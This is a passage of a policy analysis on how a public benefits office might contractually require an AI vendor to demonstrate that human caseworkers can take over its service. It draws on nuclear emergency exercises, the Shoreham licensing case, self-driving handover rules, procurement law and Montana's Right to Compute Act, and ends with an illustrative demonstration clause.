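US nuclear plants have to rehearse an accident in front of outside observers. Appendix E to Part 50 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires each plant to exercise its onsite emergency plan every two years. State and local authorities also exercise their plans, including the decision to warn the public. The public doesn't have to take part, so nobody evacuates a town. The plant can use a simulator instead of its control room.

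During an exercise at a nuclear plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) evaluates what happens inside the plant and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates what happens outside it, according to an NRC notice. The NRC's inspection procedure allots 80 to 85 hours to each exercise, and its inspectors also judge how well the plant's staff critique their own performance.

Some tasks have a time limit, such as notifying state and local governments within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, but regulators don't pass or fail a plant on any single number. They must find "reasonable assurance" that adequate measures to protect people "can and will be taken". If they can't, or if they can't tell whether the emergency staff have kept their key skills, the plant must hold a remedial exercise. Few rules in any sector address skill retention this explicitly. The plant must also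 correct any weakness that its own critique identifies.

Plants must also hold drills between the graded exercises. During these drills, instructors can help and staff can work through a problem at their own pace. A benefits office could likewise separate practice from testing by letting caseworkers ask for help on their monthly practice day but not during the yearly test.

The exercises are expensive, and plants once had to hold them every year. A petitioner cited in NRC (1996) called the yearly exercise resource-intensive but "of marginal importance to safety", and the NRC has since changed the requirement to one exercise every two years, with drills in between. In July 2026 it proposed to relax its approach again by letting plants with any type of reactor choose "performance-based" emergency planning, which gives them more freedom over their methods as long as they meet set objectives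 (NRC, 2026).

### How an exercise held up Shoreham's license

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built the Shoreham nuclear plant east of New York City. New York State and the local governments opposed the plant and wouldn't take part in emergency planning, so LILCO set up an emergency organization of its own employees and contractors. No applicant for a reactor license had done this before. FEMA observed the organization's evacuation rehearsal on February 13, 1986.

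The NRC's *Initial Decision* (1988), a ruling by a three-judge panel, describes what went wrong. The organizers surprised the staff with two simulated accidents, in which a gravel truck and a fuel truck blocked evacuation routes. The coordinator for those routes didn't tell superiors or colleagues about the accidents, and sent incomplete descriptions to the people who were supposed to check on them. Many traffic posts had no staff until well after traffic jams would have formed. Traffic guides largely couldn't give evacuees directions to the Nassau Coliseum, which were the basic information they would want.

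FEMA also tested the backup for a failed siren, which was a driver with a loudspeaker. Drivers took 70 minutes to warn one area and 78 to warn another. In a third, they had covered only about half the area after 90 minutes.

Most of these people had ordinary jobs at an electricity company. The exercise involved more than 1,000 of them, only one of three shifts, so each person trained just once a year. The NRC's staff pointed out that they were harder to train than police officers or firefighters, who respond to emergencies all the time. The benefits office's reservists would be in a better position because they are former caseworkers, but a plan that gave the same job to the vendor's engineers would have the same problem as LILCO's.

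LILCO held more drills afterward and argued that its staff had improved. The NRC's staff wouldn't treat those drills as decisive, because only LILCO's contractors had observed them. The panel agreed that problems remained and ruled that LILCO couldn't receive a full-power license until it corrected them. It also ruled that LILCO would have to demonstrate the corrections in an exercise graded by FEMA.

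The panel blocked the license because of breakdowns throughout the organization, and would not have done so over an isolated mistake. LILCO argued that a flaw should count as fundamental only if fixing it required far-reaching changes to the written plan, not just more training or equipment. The panel rejected this because the public would be in danger either way.

After hearing 34 witnesses over four months, the three judges disagreed about why the exercise had failed. Two partly blamed the plan, which allowed field workers to talk only to their superiors. The third, John Frye, saw no evidence for this, since the communication failures had all happened inside the emergency center. A buyer that watches a failed takeover might also be unsure whether to rewrite the plan or retrain the people.

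A second ruling, NRC's *Decision* (1988), upheld an earlier finding that the 1986 exercise of LILCO's plan had been too narrow. LILCO argued that its opponents could challenge the results but not the choice of what to test. The appeal board disagreed, because an exercise of "only a plan's strong points" would never reveal a fundamental flaw. A vendor that chose which claims to test in its own takeover exercise could pass by leaving out the weak ones.

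LILCO held another exercise in June 1988, then agreed to hand the plant to the state for a dollar. The NRC issued the operating license six weeks after the agreement, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*. LILCO had spent more than $5 billion on a plant that never operated commercially. The earlier exercise had delayed the license, but the governments' refusal to cooperate, which also forced LILCO to rely on beginners, probably did more to close the plant.

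### Handing a car back to its driver

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on highways while the person in the driver's seat does something else. It took effect in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 kilometers an hour, later raised to 130. The European Union and Japan are among those that apply it, but the United States doesn't.

When the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, for example because the highway is about to end, it signals the driver to take over. It must intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop by itself, but it normally has to wait at least ten seconds before starting to stop. A severe fault can shorten the wait.

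The car therefore has to keep driving safely after it has asked for help. At 130 kilometers an hour it covers about 360 meters in ten seconds. The stop adds more:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

If the car brakes at four meters per second squared, the hardest it should normally brake for this stop, it needs another 163 meters and nine seconds. In total, it must drive itself for about 520 meters. An autonomous service could similarly keep deciding claims during a planned handover while caseworkers get started, but it could not do so in a sudden outage.

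The maker has to demonstrate compliance to an independent testing body through track tests, road tests and an audit of its safety documents. A national authority then approves the type of car. In countries that require approval, the maker can't sell the feature without it. The authority can withdraw approval if later cars don't match the one it approved. The maker doesn't have to repeat the demonstration every year.

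The regulation sets no pass mark for how well ordinary drivers take over. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton found that 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency, so some would have missed a ten-second limit. Slow drivers are acceptable under the regulation because the car stops itself if they don't take over, whereas a benefits service that stops builds up a backlog.

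One of the regulation's safeguards would suit an autonomous service well. The car must keep checking that the driver is in the seat, wearing a seat belt and showing signs of being awake, such as blinking or moving their head. If a check fails, the car warns the driver or asks them to take over, even if the road ahead is clear. A benefits office could check every month that its listed caseworkers still work there and can log in, instead of finding out during an outage that some have left or lost access.

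| Regime | Who performs | Who watches | Pass mark | How often | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft evacuation | Maker, with volunteers and a crew | FAA | Everyone out in 90 seconds | Once per design | No approval for that many seats |
| Grid control centers | Grid operator's staff | No outsider required | Move within two hours, then run for two | Every year | Correction, possibly a fine |
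| Nuclear plants | Plant staff and public authorities | NRC and FEMA | Reasonable assurance | Every two years | Correction, possibly a remedial exercise |
| UN Regulation 157 | Carmaker | Independent testing body | Hand over, or stop safely | Once per type of car | No approval for that type |

### Whether exercises improve real performance

There is little evidence that exercises help in real emergencies, mostly because such emergencies are rare and no two are alike. A review of health emergency exercises by Elena Skryabina and colleagues (2017) found that participants generally felt better prepared and knew more, but few of the reviewed studies measured what anyone did in a real emergency afterward.

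Childbirth provides better evidence, because a large hospital sees enough of the rare emergencies to count them. In shoulder dystocia, a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth and staff have only minutes to free it. Southmead Hospital in Bristol, England, required all its maternity staff to practice on a mannequin. Tim Draycott and colleagues (2008) found that the share of affected babies who were injured fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. The study compared the years before and after the training, so other improvements could explain part of the fall. A later trial of a broader training program from the same group, in 12 maternity units in Scotland, found no clear effect on newborns' condition.

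The Bristol staff practiced the exact task they would have to perform. This is a reason to prefer exercises in which caseworkers decide claims to ones in which managers discuss who would decide them. The Scottish result suggests that a program may not work as well for people who merely adopt it.

Exercises can also prepare people for the wrong event. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, a commission of the Japanese parliament found that the national drills had been of little practical use because they hadn't assumed a severe accident or one that coincided with a natural disaster.

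### Rehearsed drills

Security exercises at American nuclear sites provide the clearest evidence of gaming in live demonstrations. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, found in 2003 that commercial plants knew the dates of mock attacks well in advance and used more guards than on a normal day. That June, guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee won all four mock attacks, although computer simulations had predicted that they would lose two. The Energy Department's inspector general found that two members of the guard force had seen the simulations beforehand.

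Emergency exercises have some protection against this. Nuclear plants must use scenarios that don't let participants respond from "preconditioning", and must vary them over an eight-year cycle. For example, one exercise must involve an attack on the site, and another must become serious very quickly. For certain uranium enrichment plants, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires that most participants not know the scenario, and that people who aren't directly responsible for carrying out the plan critique the exercise.

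Making an exercise unannounced doesn't remove the problem entirely, because people may work harder when somebody is watching. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena (2017) studied unannounced inspections of US hospitals. Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. This small difference suggests that caseworkers would perform slightly better than usual even in an unannounced takeover exercise.

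Practicing for a takeover exercise makes the service safer, even if the caseworkers' only motive is to pass, because they are the people who would take over. By contrast, coaching volunteers for an evacuation test wouldn't help the public, because later passengers wouldn't have had the coaching. The result of a takeover exercise is misleading, though, if caseworkers learn the answers to particular claims or the office borrows ten experts for the day.

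### Where an AI service differs

A license gives a regulator power that a buyer usually lacks. LILCO couldn't run its $5 billion Shoreham plant without one, so it had to keep holding exercises until regulators were satisfied. An AI vendor that dislikes a benefits office's demands can sell to an office that asks for less. An office that holds up a vendor's service also delays something it wants, whereas the NRC didn't need Shoreham's electricity.

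A grid operator or a nuclear plant can order its own employees to take part in a demonstration, but a takeover of an AI service may depend on the buyer, the vendor and the model's developer, none of which can order the others' staff to take part. Shoreham is the nearest parallel, since LILCO couldn't make the county's police direct traffic, and the replacements it could command did the job badly.

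The failure is also easier to recognize in the older sectors. An evacuation test starts with a signal, and the loss of a control room is obvious. Staff can more easily miss an AI system operating harmfully, and an exercise that opens with "the AI is off" doesn't test whether they would notice. Nuclear exercises do test this, because plant staff have to work out from their instruments what is happening and how serious it is before they declare an emergency. A benefits office could likewise insert wrong decisions into a simulation and measure how long its staff take to stop the system.

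Finally, an airliner's design may stay in production for decades, while a vendor can replace its AI model several times a year. Repeating a full exercise for every new version would be impractical and often unnecessary. If a new model decides the same claims and keeps the same records, the caseworkers' task during an outage hasn't changed. Giving the AI more of the work may matter more, even if the model stays the same. If the vendor let the AI decide appeals as well, for example, the 15 caseworkers would lose the only claims work they still did, and last year's result would soon be a poor guide to whether they could take over.

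## Whether a buyer can require a vendor to demonstrate takeover

A buyer can't withhold a license as a regulator can, so it has only its contract to rely on. The argument that this is enough has four premises:

1. Procurement law allows the buyer to require a takeover demonstration.
2. The vendor controls the things it would have to demonstrate.
3. The buyer has enough bargaining power to make the vendor agree.
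4. The buyer can afford to act if the vendor fails.

The legal premise mostly concerns public bodies, since a private buyer such as a bank can ask its vendor for any lawful term. The premise about control is the weakest as stated, because the people who would take over often work for the buyer rather than the vendor.

### What European procurement law allows

Directive 2014/24/EU governs most large public contracts in the European Union. Article 42 lets a buyer specify what it needs by performance or function, as long as bidders can tell what they are bidding for. The benefits office could require the AI service to stop within an hour of an order and produce a list of every open claim, with the steps already taken on each. It could also require that trained caseworkers be able to work from that list.

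The specification can't create unjustified obstacles to competition. In *Roche Lietuva* (2018), a case about a Lithuanian clinic's laboratory equipment, the EU's Court of Justice warned that more detailed specifications carry a greater risk of favoring one manufacturer. A rule that every bidder must employ 20 former caseworkers would exclude a vendor that could hand over smoothly to the office's own staff, so the office does better to specify the result it needs.

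Article 44 lets a buyer require a test report from an accredited body. But the buyer must accept other evidence, such as a technical file, from a bidder that couldn't get a report in time through no fault of its own. A laboratory could test the stop function but not the office's caseworkers, so the office needs its own exercise.

The office could also award points for takeover when it compares bids. Under Article 67, award criteria must relate to the subject of the contract, and the buyer must be able to verify what bidders claim. The Court of Justice applied both principles under an earlier law in *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003). An Austrian public buyer of electricity had given 45% of the points for renewable power. The Court accepted that weighting, but objected that the buyer counted only the amount a bidder could supply beyond the buyer's own needs and had no way to check the figures.

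By the same reasoning, the benefits office can't award points for a vendor's ability to rescue other customers. If it awards points for a promise that caseworkers can take over within a day, it needs a way to check that promise. A demonstration is a good way to check, so the office has a legal reason to hold one.

Article 70 lets a buyer set conditions on how the vendor performs the contract, if they relate to the contract's subject and the buyer announces them in the procurement documents. A yearly demonstration of takeover fits naturally among these conditions. The date a requirement takes effect also matters. In the 2005 case *Contse*, a Spanish health body buying home breathing treatment required bidders to have an office open in the provincial capital when they bid. The Court found it disproportionate to demand this so early, even though patients' lives might depend on the service. A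 buyer that wants standby staff should therefore require the vendor to have them by the day the service starts, not by the day bids are due.

A vendor could still object that a demonstration is disproportionate, since Article 18 requires buyers to act proportionately. The strength of that objection depends on the size of the exercise. On the invented figures used earlier, paying 20 caseworkers for a day would cost about £4,400, or a quarter of 1% of the vendor's £1.8 million yearly charge. Switching the AI off for four weeks would be much harder to defend, because even if the caseworkers decided every urgent claim, 34,000 ordinary claims would be waiting at the end.

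The European Commission planned to propose a new Public Procurement Act in 2026. The act would not bind buyers until the European Parliament and the member states adopted it and it took effect, so the 2014 directive still applies.

### British and American rules

The Procurement Act 2023 has applied to new procurements in most of the UK since February 2025, though Scotland has its own rules. Under the Act, a buyer can design its own competitive procedure if it is proportionate to the contract's nature, complexity and cost. The benefits office could invite the last two bidders to hand over 200 copied claims to its caseworkers, then score how well the caseworkers could continue them. It would have to announce the scoring beforehand and treat both bidders alike.

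For contracts worth more than £5 million, the Act generally requires the buyer to publish at least three performance indicators and assess the vendor against them at least once a year. A three-year contract at £1.8 million a year would qualify. The office could make the result of a takeover exercise one of the indicators, so that the public would learn whether the vendor's part had worked.

American law also allows testing, but it protects ordinary commercial terms more strongly. The standard federal clause for commercial purchases, FAR 52.212-4, lets the government test services that a contractor offers for acceptance and require the contractor to redo work that falls short at no extra charge. However, the long-standing text of FAR Part 12 stops contracting officers from adding terms that conflict with customary commercial practice unless they get a waiver, though the current rewrite of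 the regulations may change that text.

The commercial-practice rule underlies one of the industry's main complaints about GSA's March draft clause on AI. *Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001, Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), by TechNet, which represents technology companies, argues that the draft would force vendors to build a separate product for the government. TechNet considers this incompatible with GSA's contracts, which exist to buy what is already sold commercially.

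The complaint has some force if a demonstration requires a vendor to redesign its product, but much less if the demonstration uses functions the product already has. Commercial customers also restore backups and test data exports, so an agency that asks to watch an export isn't asking for anything unusual. An exercise in which caseworkers decide claims by hand is less customary, but most of the exercise takes place in the agency's own office and doesn't change the vendor's software.

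On balance, procurement law in all three systems allows a buyer to require a demonstration of takeover, provided the buyer states the requirement early, ties it to the service and keeps it proportionate. The law also restricts large changes to a signed contract, so the buyer should include a clear option for further demonstrations from the start.

### What the vendor can fairly be made to show

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement represents companies that sell to the US government. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), which responds to the June version of the clause, it writes, "Contractors can only be responsible for matters within their control." Most of these contractors use or build on someone else's language model. They can't stop the developer's employees from reading data, for example, or make the developer reveal how the model reached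 an answer.

GSA's clause would also override conflicting commercial terms. The Coalition points out that this gives the contractor a duty it has no means of performing. A contractor would have to certify within 30 days whether its model follows foreign laws or policies, and the developer may refuse to disclose that information.

The objection applies even more strongly to takeover. The vendor doesn't control how many caseworkers the benefits office keeps, and it can't fix the problem if they have forgotten how to decide claims. A contract that made the vendor liable whenever the caseworkers missed their target of 300 urgent claims a day would penalize it for the office's staffing. A sensible vendor would refuse the term or charge a great deal for the risk.

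The buyer can meet this objection by dividing the duty. The table shows a fair division for an office that plans to use its own caseworkers.

| What takeover needs | The vendor demonstrates | The office demonstrates |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The AI stops when the office orders it | Named staff can give the order, and caseworkers can lawfully decide claims |
| Access and data | The export is complete and the logins work | Caseworkers can open the files on the office's computers |
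| Unfinished work | The list shows every open claim and each step taken | Caseworkers can continue those claims without paying anyone twice |
| Skill | It has delivered the promised training and manuals | Caseworkers decide claims correctly at the required pace |
| Enough people, in time | Its engineers arrive when the contract requires | Enough caseworkers start on time and can continue for four weeks |

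The office therefore can't require the vendor alone to demonstrate human takeover. It can require the vendor to demonstrate everything the caseworkers need from it, in an exercise where the caseworkers demonstrate the rest. If the contract makes the vendor's staff the fallback, the vendor also controls how many of them there are and how skilled they are, and should have to demonstrate both.

If the duty is divided between the vendor and the buyer, each may blame the other for a failure. Suppose 20 caseworkers are each expected to decide 15 urgent claims, but each decides only 10. The vendor says the caseworkers are out of practice, and the office says the vendor's list is unreadable.

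To find out whether the vendor's records are slowing its staff, the office could give ten of them the vendor's list and give the other ten staff members files that a clerk has put in order by hand. If people in the first group decide ten claims each and people in the second decide 15, the vendor's records are probably at fault. If both groups decide ten each, the office should look first at its own training and systems. The groups should swap roles the next day with different claims, in case one group is better at the work.

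### When the vendor blames the model's developer

The Coalition wants a "safe harbor" that protects contractors from liability when they break a requirement because a model's developer refuses to cooperate. It also wants contractors to have to make only commercially reasonable efforts to get information or commitments from the developer.

A safe harbor that broad would excuse too much in a takeover. A vendor might keep the only record of each claim's progress in an account with the developer. If the developer refused to release the record, the vendor would escape liability for a weakness in its own design. The vendor's own software sends each claim to the model, receives the answer and orders the payment, so it can record every step and give caseworkers most of what they need without the developer. A narrower safe harbor would be fair. It could excuse the vendor if the developer withdrew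 the model without warning, as happened with Fable 5, but still require the vendor to hand over the open claims.

Ownership of the records is also disputed. The Coalition wants contractors to keep their rights in security logs, usage data and the schemas that describe how they organize data. TechNet likewise objects to treating logs and audit records as government property, because providers use them to maintain and improve their services. A caseworker taking over from the AI might need some of these records to see that it has already paid half a claim.

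The office doesn't need to own them, though. It needs a right to read and copy the history of its own claims, including after the contract ends. It also doesn't need the vendor's instructions to the model or an explanation of how the model reasons, which are the secrets vendors most want to protect. A caseworker who knows that the AI asked for a payslip on Tuesday can finish the claim without knowing how it decided to ask.

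### Whether the buyer has enough bargaining power

A buyer can have the legal right to ask for a demonstration but find no vendor willing to sell on those terms. TechNet describes a market where vendors sell on standard terms, and a small reseller can't change the conditions set by the cloud provider or the model's developer. It adds that new AI companies are "least able to deviate from standard commercial terms", so special requirements may drive away the companies with the newest ideas.

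TechNet's members benefit if buyers believe this, but there is independent evidence that even very large buyers don't always get the terms they want. The Pentagon couldn't persuade Anthropic to accept all lawful uses of Claude. GSA narrowed its clause between March and June 2026 after companies commented on it, and the Coalition thanked the agency for listening. But OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The Pentagon's bargaining power came from having another supplier, which a small benefits office may not have.

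However many vendors there are, the office can refuse a bad contract before it automates, because it already has a working service with 100 caseworkers. Refusing would mean giving up a net saving of £2.28 million a year. But the vendor would lose a £1.8 million contract, and demonstrating a stop function and a data export would cost it far less than that. The office's position is much worse at renewal, when 85 caseworkers have left.

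Small vendors have a better case for special treatment, since a demonstration costs about the same whether the contract is large or small. Suppose the vendor's part costs £60,000 to prepare. That is about 3% of the yearly charge for the benefits office, but 40% of a £150,000 contract with a small town. Under the UK's Procurement Act, public buyers must consider whether they can remove barriers to small companies. The town could pay for the demonstration as a separate item in the bid, or accept a simple component test if an outage would harm few people.

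Joint purchasing would help both sides. European law allows public bodies to buy together or through a central purchasing body. If 30 offices bought the same service together, the vendor could demonstrate its part once, at a cost of £2,000 per office. A vendor that refused the term would be turning away all 30 customers. Each office would still have to test its own caseworkers. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2024/1773 similarly lets banks pool audits and technical tests of a shared supplier.

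British banks can also involve their regulator. In chapter 6 of SS2/21, the PRA says a bank should tell it if a material outsourcing supplier can't or won't agree to terms the bank needs to meet its regulatory obligations. One bank's report may achieve little, but the PRA could notice if ten banks reported the same vendor, and a vendor that wants to sell to banks has reason to avoid that.

This pressure is limited because no PRA rule requires a human takeover demonstration. A vendor that refuses one isn't necessarily preventing the bank from complying. The bank has a stronger complaint if its continuity plan relies on people and it can't test that plan without the vendor's data. A bank whose plan relies on a second AI system couldn't make that complaint. Public bodies generally have no supervisor to report a vendor to, which is another reason for them to buy together.

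### Whether failure can have consequences

Suppose the benefits office holds its first demonstration two years into the contract, and the vendor fails badly. The export is unreadable and nobody can tell which claims the AI has partly paid. The office has the right to end the contract, but the worse the vendor's failure, the harder that right is to use, because 15 caseworkers would have to handle 2,000 claims a day with useless records.

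Termination is the remedy that a dependent buyer is least able to use, and the vendor knows this and may reasonably treat the threat as empty. This is the most serious problem in the argument, and stronger penalties don't solve it. TechNet relied on termination when it opposed a term in the March draft that made vendors pay decommissioning costs, arguing that the government can already terminate a contract for cause.

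The office can largely avoid the problem by having the vendor demonstrate takeover before the office depends on the AI. It might introduce the AI in stages and let caseworkers go only after the vendor has passed at each stage. If the vendor fails while 60 caseworkers remain, they can still decide 1,200 claims a day. Suspending the AI for ten working days would then leave 8,000 claims waiting, less than half the 17,000 that would build up with 15 caseworkers. If the vendor fails before the office accepts the service, nobody has lost a job and the office can wait. Introducing the AI in stages does delay part of the saving.

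Later failures need consequences that leave the AI running, such as withholding part of a payment or refusing to give the AI more of the work. British public bodies can also affect a vendor's future sales, because the Procurement Act lets them exclude a bidder that performed an earlier public contract poorly and didn't improve when given a proper chance. A vendor that sells mainly to government would take that risk seriously, but one with thousands of private customers might not.

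If the office's own part of the takeover exercise fails, the office has nobody to penalize. It needs to train or hire caseworkers, and a finance director who has already counted the saving may prefer not to repeat the exercise. A contract can't do much about a buyer that doesn't want to know whether its staff can take over, so somebody outside the contract has to impose the duty to test.

### Montana's original bill

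A legislature can impose a duty on every operator at once, so that no buyer has to bargain for it. Montana briefly considered such a duty. As introduced in January 2025, Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) covered critical infrastructure, such as a dam or a wastewater plant, that an AI system controlled in whole or in part. It would have required whoever used the AI to be able to switch off its control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Each year, they would also have had to review and test a policy that included a fallback for operating without the AI.

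The bill went further than most exit and continuity rules because it required control to return to people, so an operator couldn't comply by using a second AI system alone. It still fell well short of requiring a takeover demonstration. It didn't define a reasonable time, set a minimum level of service or require anyone to watch the test, so an operator might have tested its policy just by discussing it around a table. It also didn't name a regulator or a penalty.

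The bill's sponsor, Republican senator Daniel Zolnikov, then requested the amendment that removed these duties. The Montana Legislature's amended text replaced them with a duty to develop a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognized framework. It also limited the duty to "critical" AI, which makes consequential decisions or is a substantial factor in them, and exempted many routine tools.

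A Senate committee passed the amended bill on February 25. *2025 Capitol Tracker* (Olness and Dietrich, 2025) reports that the full Senate approved it 50 to 0 and the House 61 to 38, with only three House Democrats in favor. The governor signed it on April 16. The tracker still uses the bill's old description, "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", but the law does not require shutdowns.

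As enacted, Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) lets an operator write the policy after it has started using the AI, and sets no deadline. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The policy doesn't have to include a fallback, and nobody has to test it. The Act refers to an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard for AI, apparently meaning ISO/IEC 42001, and the same number appears in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

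### The arguments for weakening it

The published versions of the bill give no reason for the amendment, and news reports quote Zolnikov only on the bill as a whole. Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana* quotes him on his general approach: "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way." A costly duty on companies that use AI was an awkward fit for the bill, whose main purpose was to protect a "right to compute", under which the state needs a compelling reason to restrict people's lawful use of computers. The bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank on whose board Zolnikov sits, according to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*.

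Supporters of the change could also have fairly argued that the original was too broad. It covered any machine-learning system with partial control of a facility, which might include a program that helps a small water plant schedule its pumps. But the amendment fixed this problem by limiting the law to critical AI, and legislators could have kept the takeover duty for that smaller group.

Another possible argument, that detailed technology laws soon become outdated, doesn't favor the amendment. "Revert to human control" names no technology and would still make sense in 20 years, whereas the final Act lists particular frameworks and gives the wrong number for one of them. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made the argument about technology laws in general in an article by Murphy (2025), published while the bill was before the legislature.

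Even some supporters of a right to compute think it is compatible with a takeover duty. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault of the pro-technology Abundance Institute accept that states can require "human override mechanisms" for critical infrastructure. They cite Montana's law as a model of targeted safeguards, though the law's only safeguard of this kind is the policy.

The amendment may also make it harder for Montana to require a takeover test later. The Act's list of government actions that may need a compelling reason includes a "condition" or "test" that restricts the use of computers. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) explains that this standard, called strict scrutiny, is very difficult for a government to meet. The original bill listed a return to human control as a qualifying reason, but the final Act lists the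 development of a risk management policy instead. The list of reasons isn't exhaustive, so a court could still accept a takeover test, but the state would have to argue for it.

A Montana agency that buys an AI service can probably still require in its contract that the vendor demonstrate human takeover. The Act protects the private use of computers, and a vendor that dislikes the agency's terms is free not to bid.

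### The model act and Ohio's bill

Other states may adopt even fewer requirements than Montana kept. ALEC, a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses that drafts model laws, has published its own version, the *Right to Compute Act*, which doesn't require operators to do anything. It mentions a risk management policy only as an example of something important enough to justify a restriction, so a state that adopted the text unchanged wouldn't require even that policy.

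Ohio's bill is somewhat stronger. Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would require operators of AI-controlled infrastructure to have a policy before they deploy the system or within a reasonable time afterward, but it wouldn't require takeover capability or a test. It lists the "continued and reliable operation" of critical infrastructure among the state's compelling interests, which would give Ohio a better basis than Montana has for requiring a takeover test later. A House committee had approved the bill by August 2026, but the full House hadn't passed it, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page.

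None of these texts would cover the benefits office, because deciding claims isn't critical infrastructure the way a dam or a power plant is. Its claimants therefore depend on the terms the office writes into its contract while it still has 100 caseworkers.

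## What a demonstration clause would say

No public contract or tender from 2025 or 2026 appears to require people to take over an AI service while observers measure how well they do it. Such a requirement may still exist, since buyers redact many contracts and never publish others. The benefits office would have to draft its own clause, but British government contracts already contain most of the terms it needs.

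The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and other benefits in Britain, had a good opportunity to use such a clause. In early 2026 it was looking for AI to ask callers what they want and send them to the right employee or self-service option. HTN's *DWP posts £19.5 million tender for conversational AI* (2026) reports that the draft contract covered performance levels and an outline implementation plan, but mentions no exercise in which employees would route calls without the AI. DWP intended to use a standard contract and change it only as far as this purchase required, according to the notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. A buyer with that policy would have to argue that its service specifically needs a takeover clause.

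DWP's *Schedule 26 (Service Continuity Plan and Corporate Resolution Planning)* (2023) comes closer. It is part of a contract that the department classed as critical and that has to work alongside an automated phone platform. It includes the supervised yearly test from the government's template, but that test can still involve only machines.

The clause below is an illustration, not legal advice. Its figures are invented to fit the benefits office, which receives 2,000 claims a day, 300 of them urgent, and has 15 caseworkers left.

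### The service people must provide

> 1. This clause covers decisions on urgent claims, which applicants identify by ticking a box on the claim form.
> 2. On each day of a demonstration, people must decide 300 urgent claims without help from the AI system. Of 100 decisions chosen at random, no more than ten may be wrong.
> 3. People must make their first decision within four hours of the order to stop the AI system, and continue for three eight-hour working days from then.

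The clause leaves out the other 1,700 claims a day because 15 people can't decide them. The UK government's *Schedule 14 (Business Continuity and Disaster Recovery)* (2025) allows for this kind of reduced service by letting the parties relax the usual performance measures while the fallback is running.

The error limit has to allow for luck. Suppose the office's caseworkers got 5% of claims wrong before it bought the AI. If the clause allowed only five errors in 100 claims, a team as good as the old one would fail more than a third of the time. With a limit of ten, that team would pass about 99% of the time, and a team that usually got 20% wrong would almost certainly fail.

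The time limit also allows a backlog to build up. If the caseworkers use all four hours, they start about 150 urgent claims behind, and decisions will stay half a day late until they decide more than 300 claims a day. To clear the backlog within three days, they would have to decide 350 a day, which takes 18 people at the old pace of 20 claims each. The office may reasonably accept this delay, but it should do so knowingly.

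Grid operators have to run their backup control centers for only two hours in a test. The benefits office needs a longer test because people get tired, and because claimants take a day or two to send in missing documents. Each day counts separately because a total wouldn't show a decline. Fifteen caseworkers who decide 22 claims each on Monday, 20 on Tuesday and 18 on Wednesday decide 900 in total, but only 270 on Wednesday, and they might decide fewer on Thursday. Three good days also don't show that they could continue for four weeks.

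### Who takes part

> 4. The office's 15 named caseworkers decide the claims. People on its standby list may replace anyone who is absent.
> 5. Within one hour of the order, the vendor must stop the AI system from acting on urgent claims. It must also hand over the file for every open urgent claim, with a list of the steps the AI system has taken. After that, the vendor's staff may not help.
> 6. The office chooses an observer who works for neither party. The observer times the demonstration and selects the decisions to recheck.

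The clause would name the people who take over, because without names the office could borrow ten experts for the week. When the PRA reviewed insurers' contingency plans, its examples of good practice included listing named contacts and the individuals and teams who would carry out the plan.

British contracts already make vendors keep some of what caseworkers would need. Under the exit terms in the UK government's template, the vendor must keep an up-to-date record of its operating procedures, detailed enough for the buyer or a new supplier to understand how it provides the service. That record might describe how the AI usually handles a missing payslip. A caseworker also needs to know whether the AI has asked a particular claimant for one, so the demonstration clause requires a list for each claim.

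Even if the vendor gives no further help, the test is easier than a bankruptcy, in which the office might not receive the files. In some years, the office could instead have its caseworkers start from its own copy of the previous night's data.

The office can borrow its rules for the observer from DWP's *Schedule 14 (Testing Procedures)* (2023), which lets DWP send witnesses with suitable skills to any test. The witnesses can't help carry out the test, but they may write their own reports and make the vendor demonstrate a repair before anyone marks a problem as solved. A suitable observer for the benefits office would be someone who can decide claims, perhaps a caseworker from another office, because an IT auditor could time the handover but couldn't tell whether a refusal was lawful.

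### Notice and repeat demonstrations

> 7. The office gives ten working days' notice of the first demonstration. For each later one, it announces a three-month period in which the demonstration will take place, but not the date.
> 8. The first demonstration takes place before the office accepts the service, and later ones at least once a year.
> 9. The office may order another demonstration if the AI system starts deciding a new kind of claim, if the vendor changes what caseworkers receive in a handover, or if four of the 15 named caseworkers leave within a year.

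Ten working days is also the notice that vendors must normally give DWP before a test. It suits a first demonstration, when both sides are still finding faults and gain nothing from surprise. Shorter notice for later demonstrations would make it harder for either side to prepare specially. The UK government's Schedule 22 lets a buyer order an extra continuity test by written notice and sets no minimum period, so asking for short notice isn't unusual.

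The observer uses whatever claims arrive that week, so nobody can learn the answers beforehand.

The events in term 9 need careful wording. The European Commission's model clauses allow an extra audit after a "substantial modification", which they define as an unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. A vendor could argue that a model upgrade planned from the start doesn't count. The definition also covers only changes to the AI system, so losing four caseworkers would not count. The UK government's wording is broader and lets the buyer order a test whenever it considers one necessary, including after a change to its underlying business processes.

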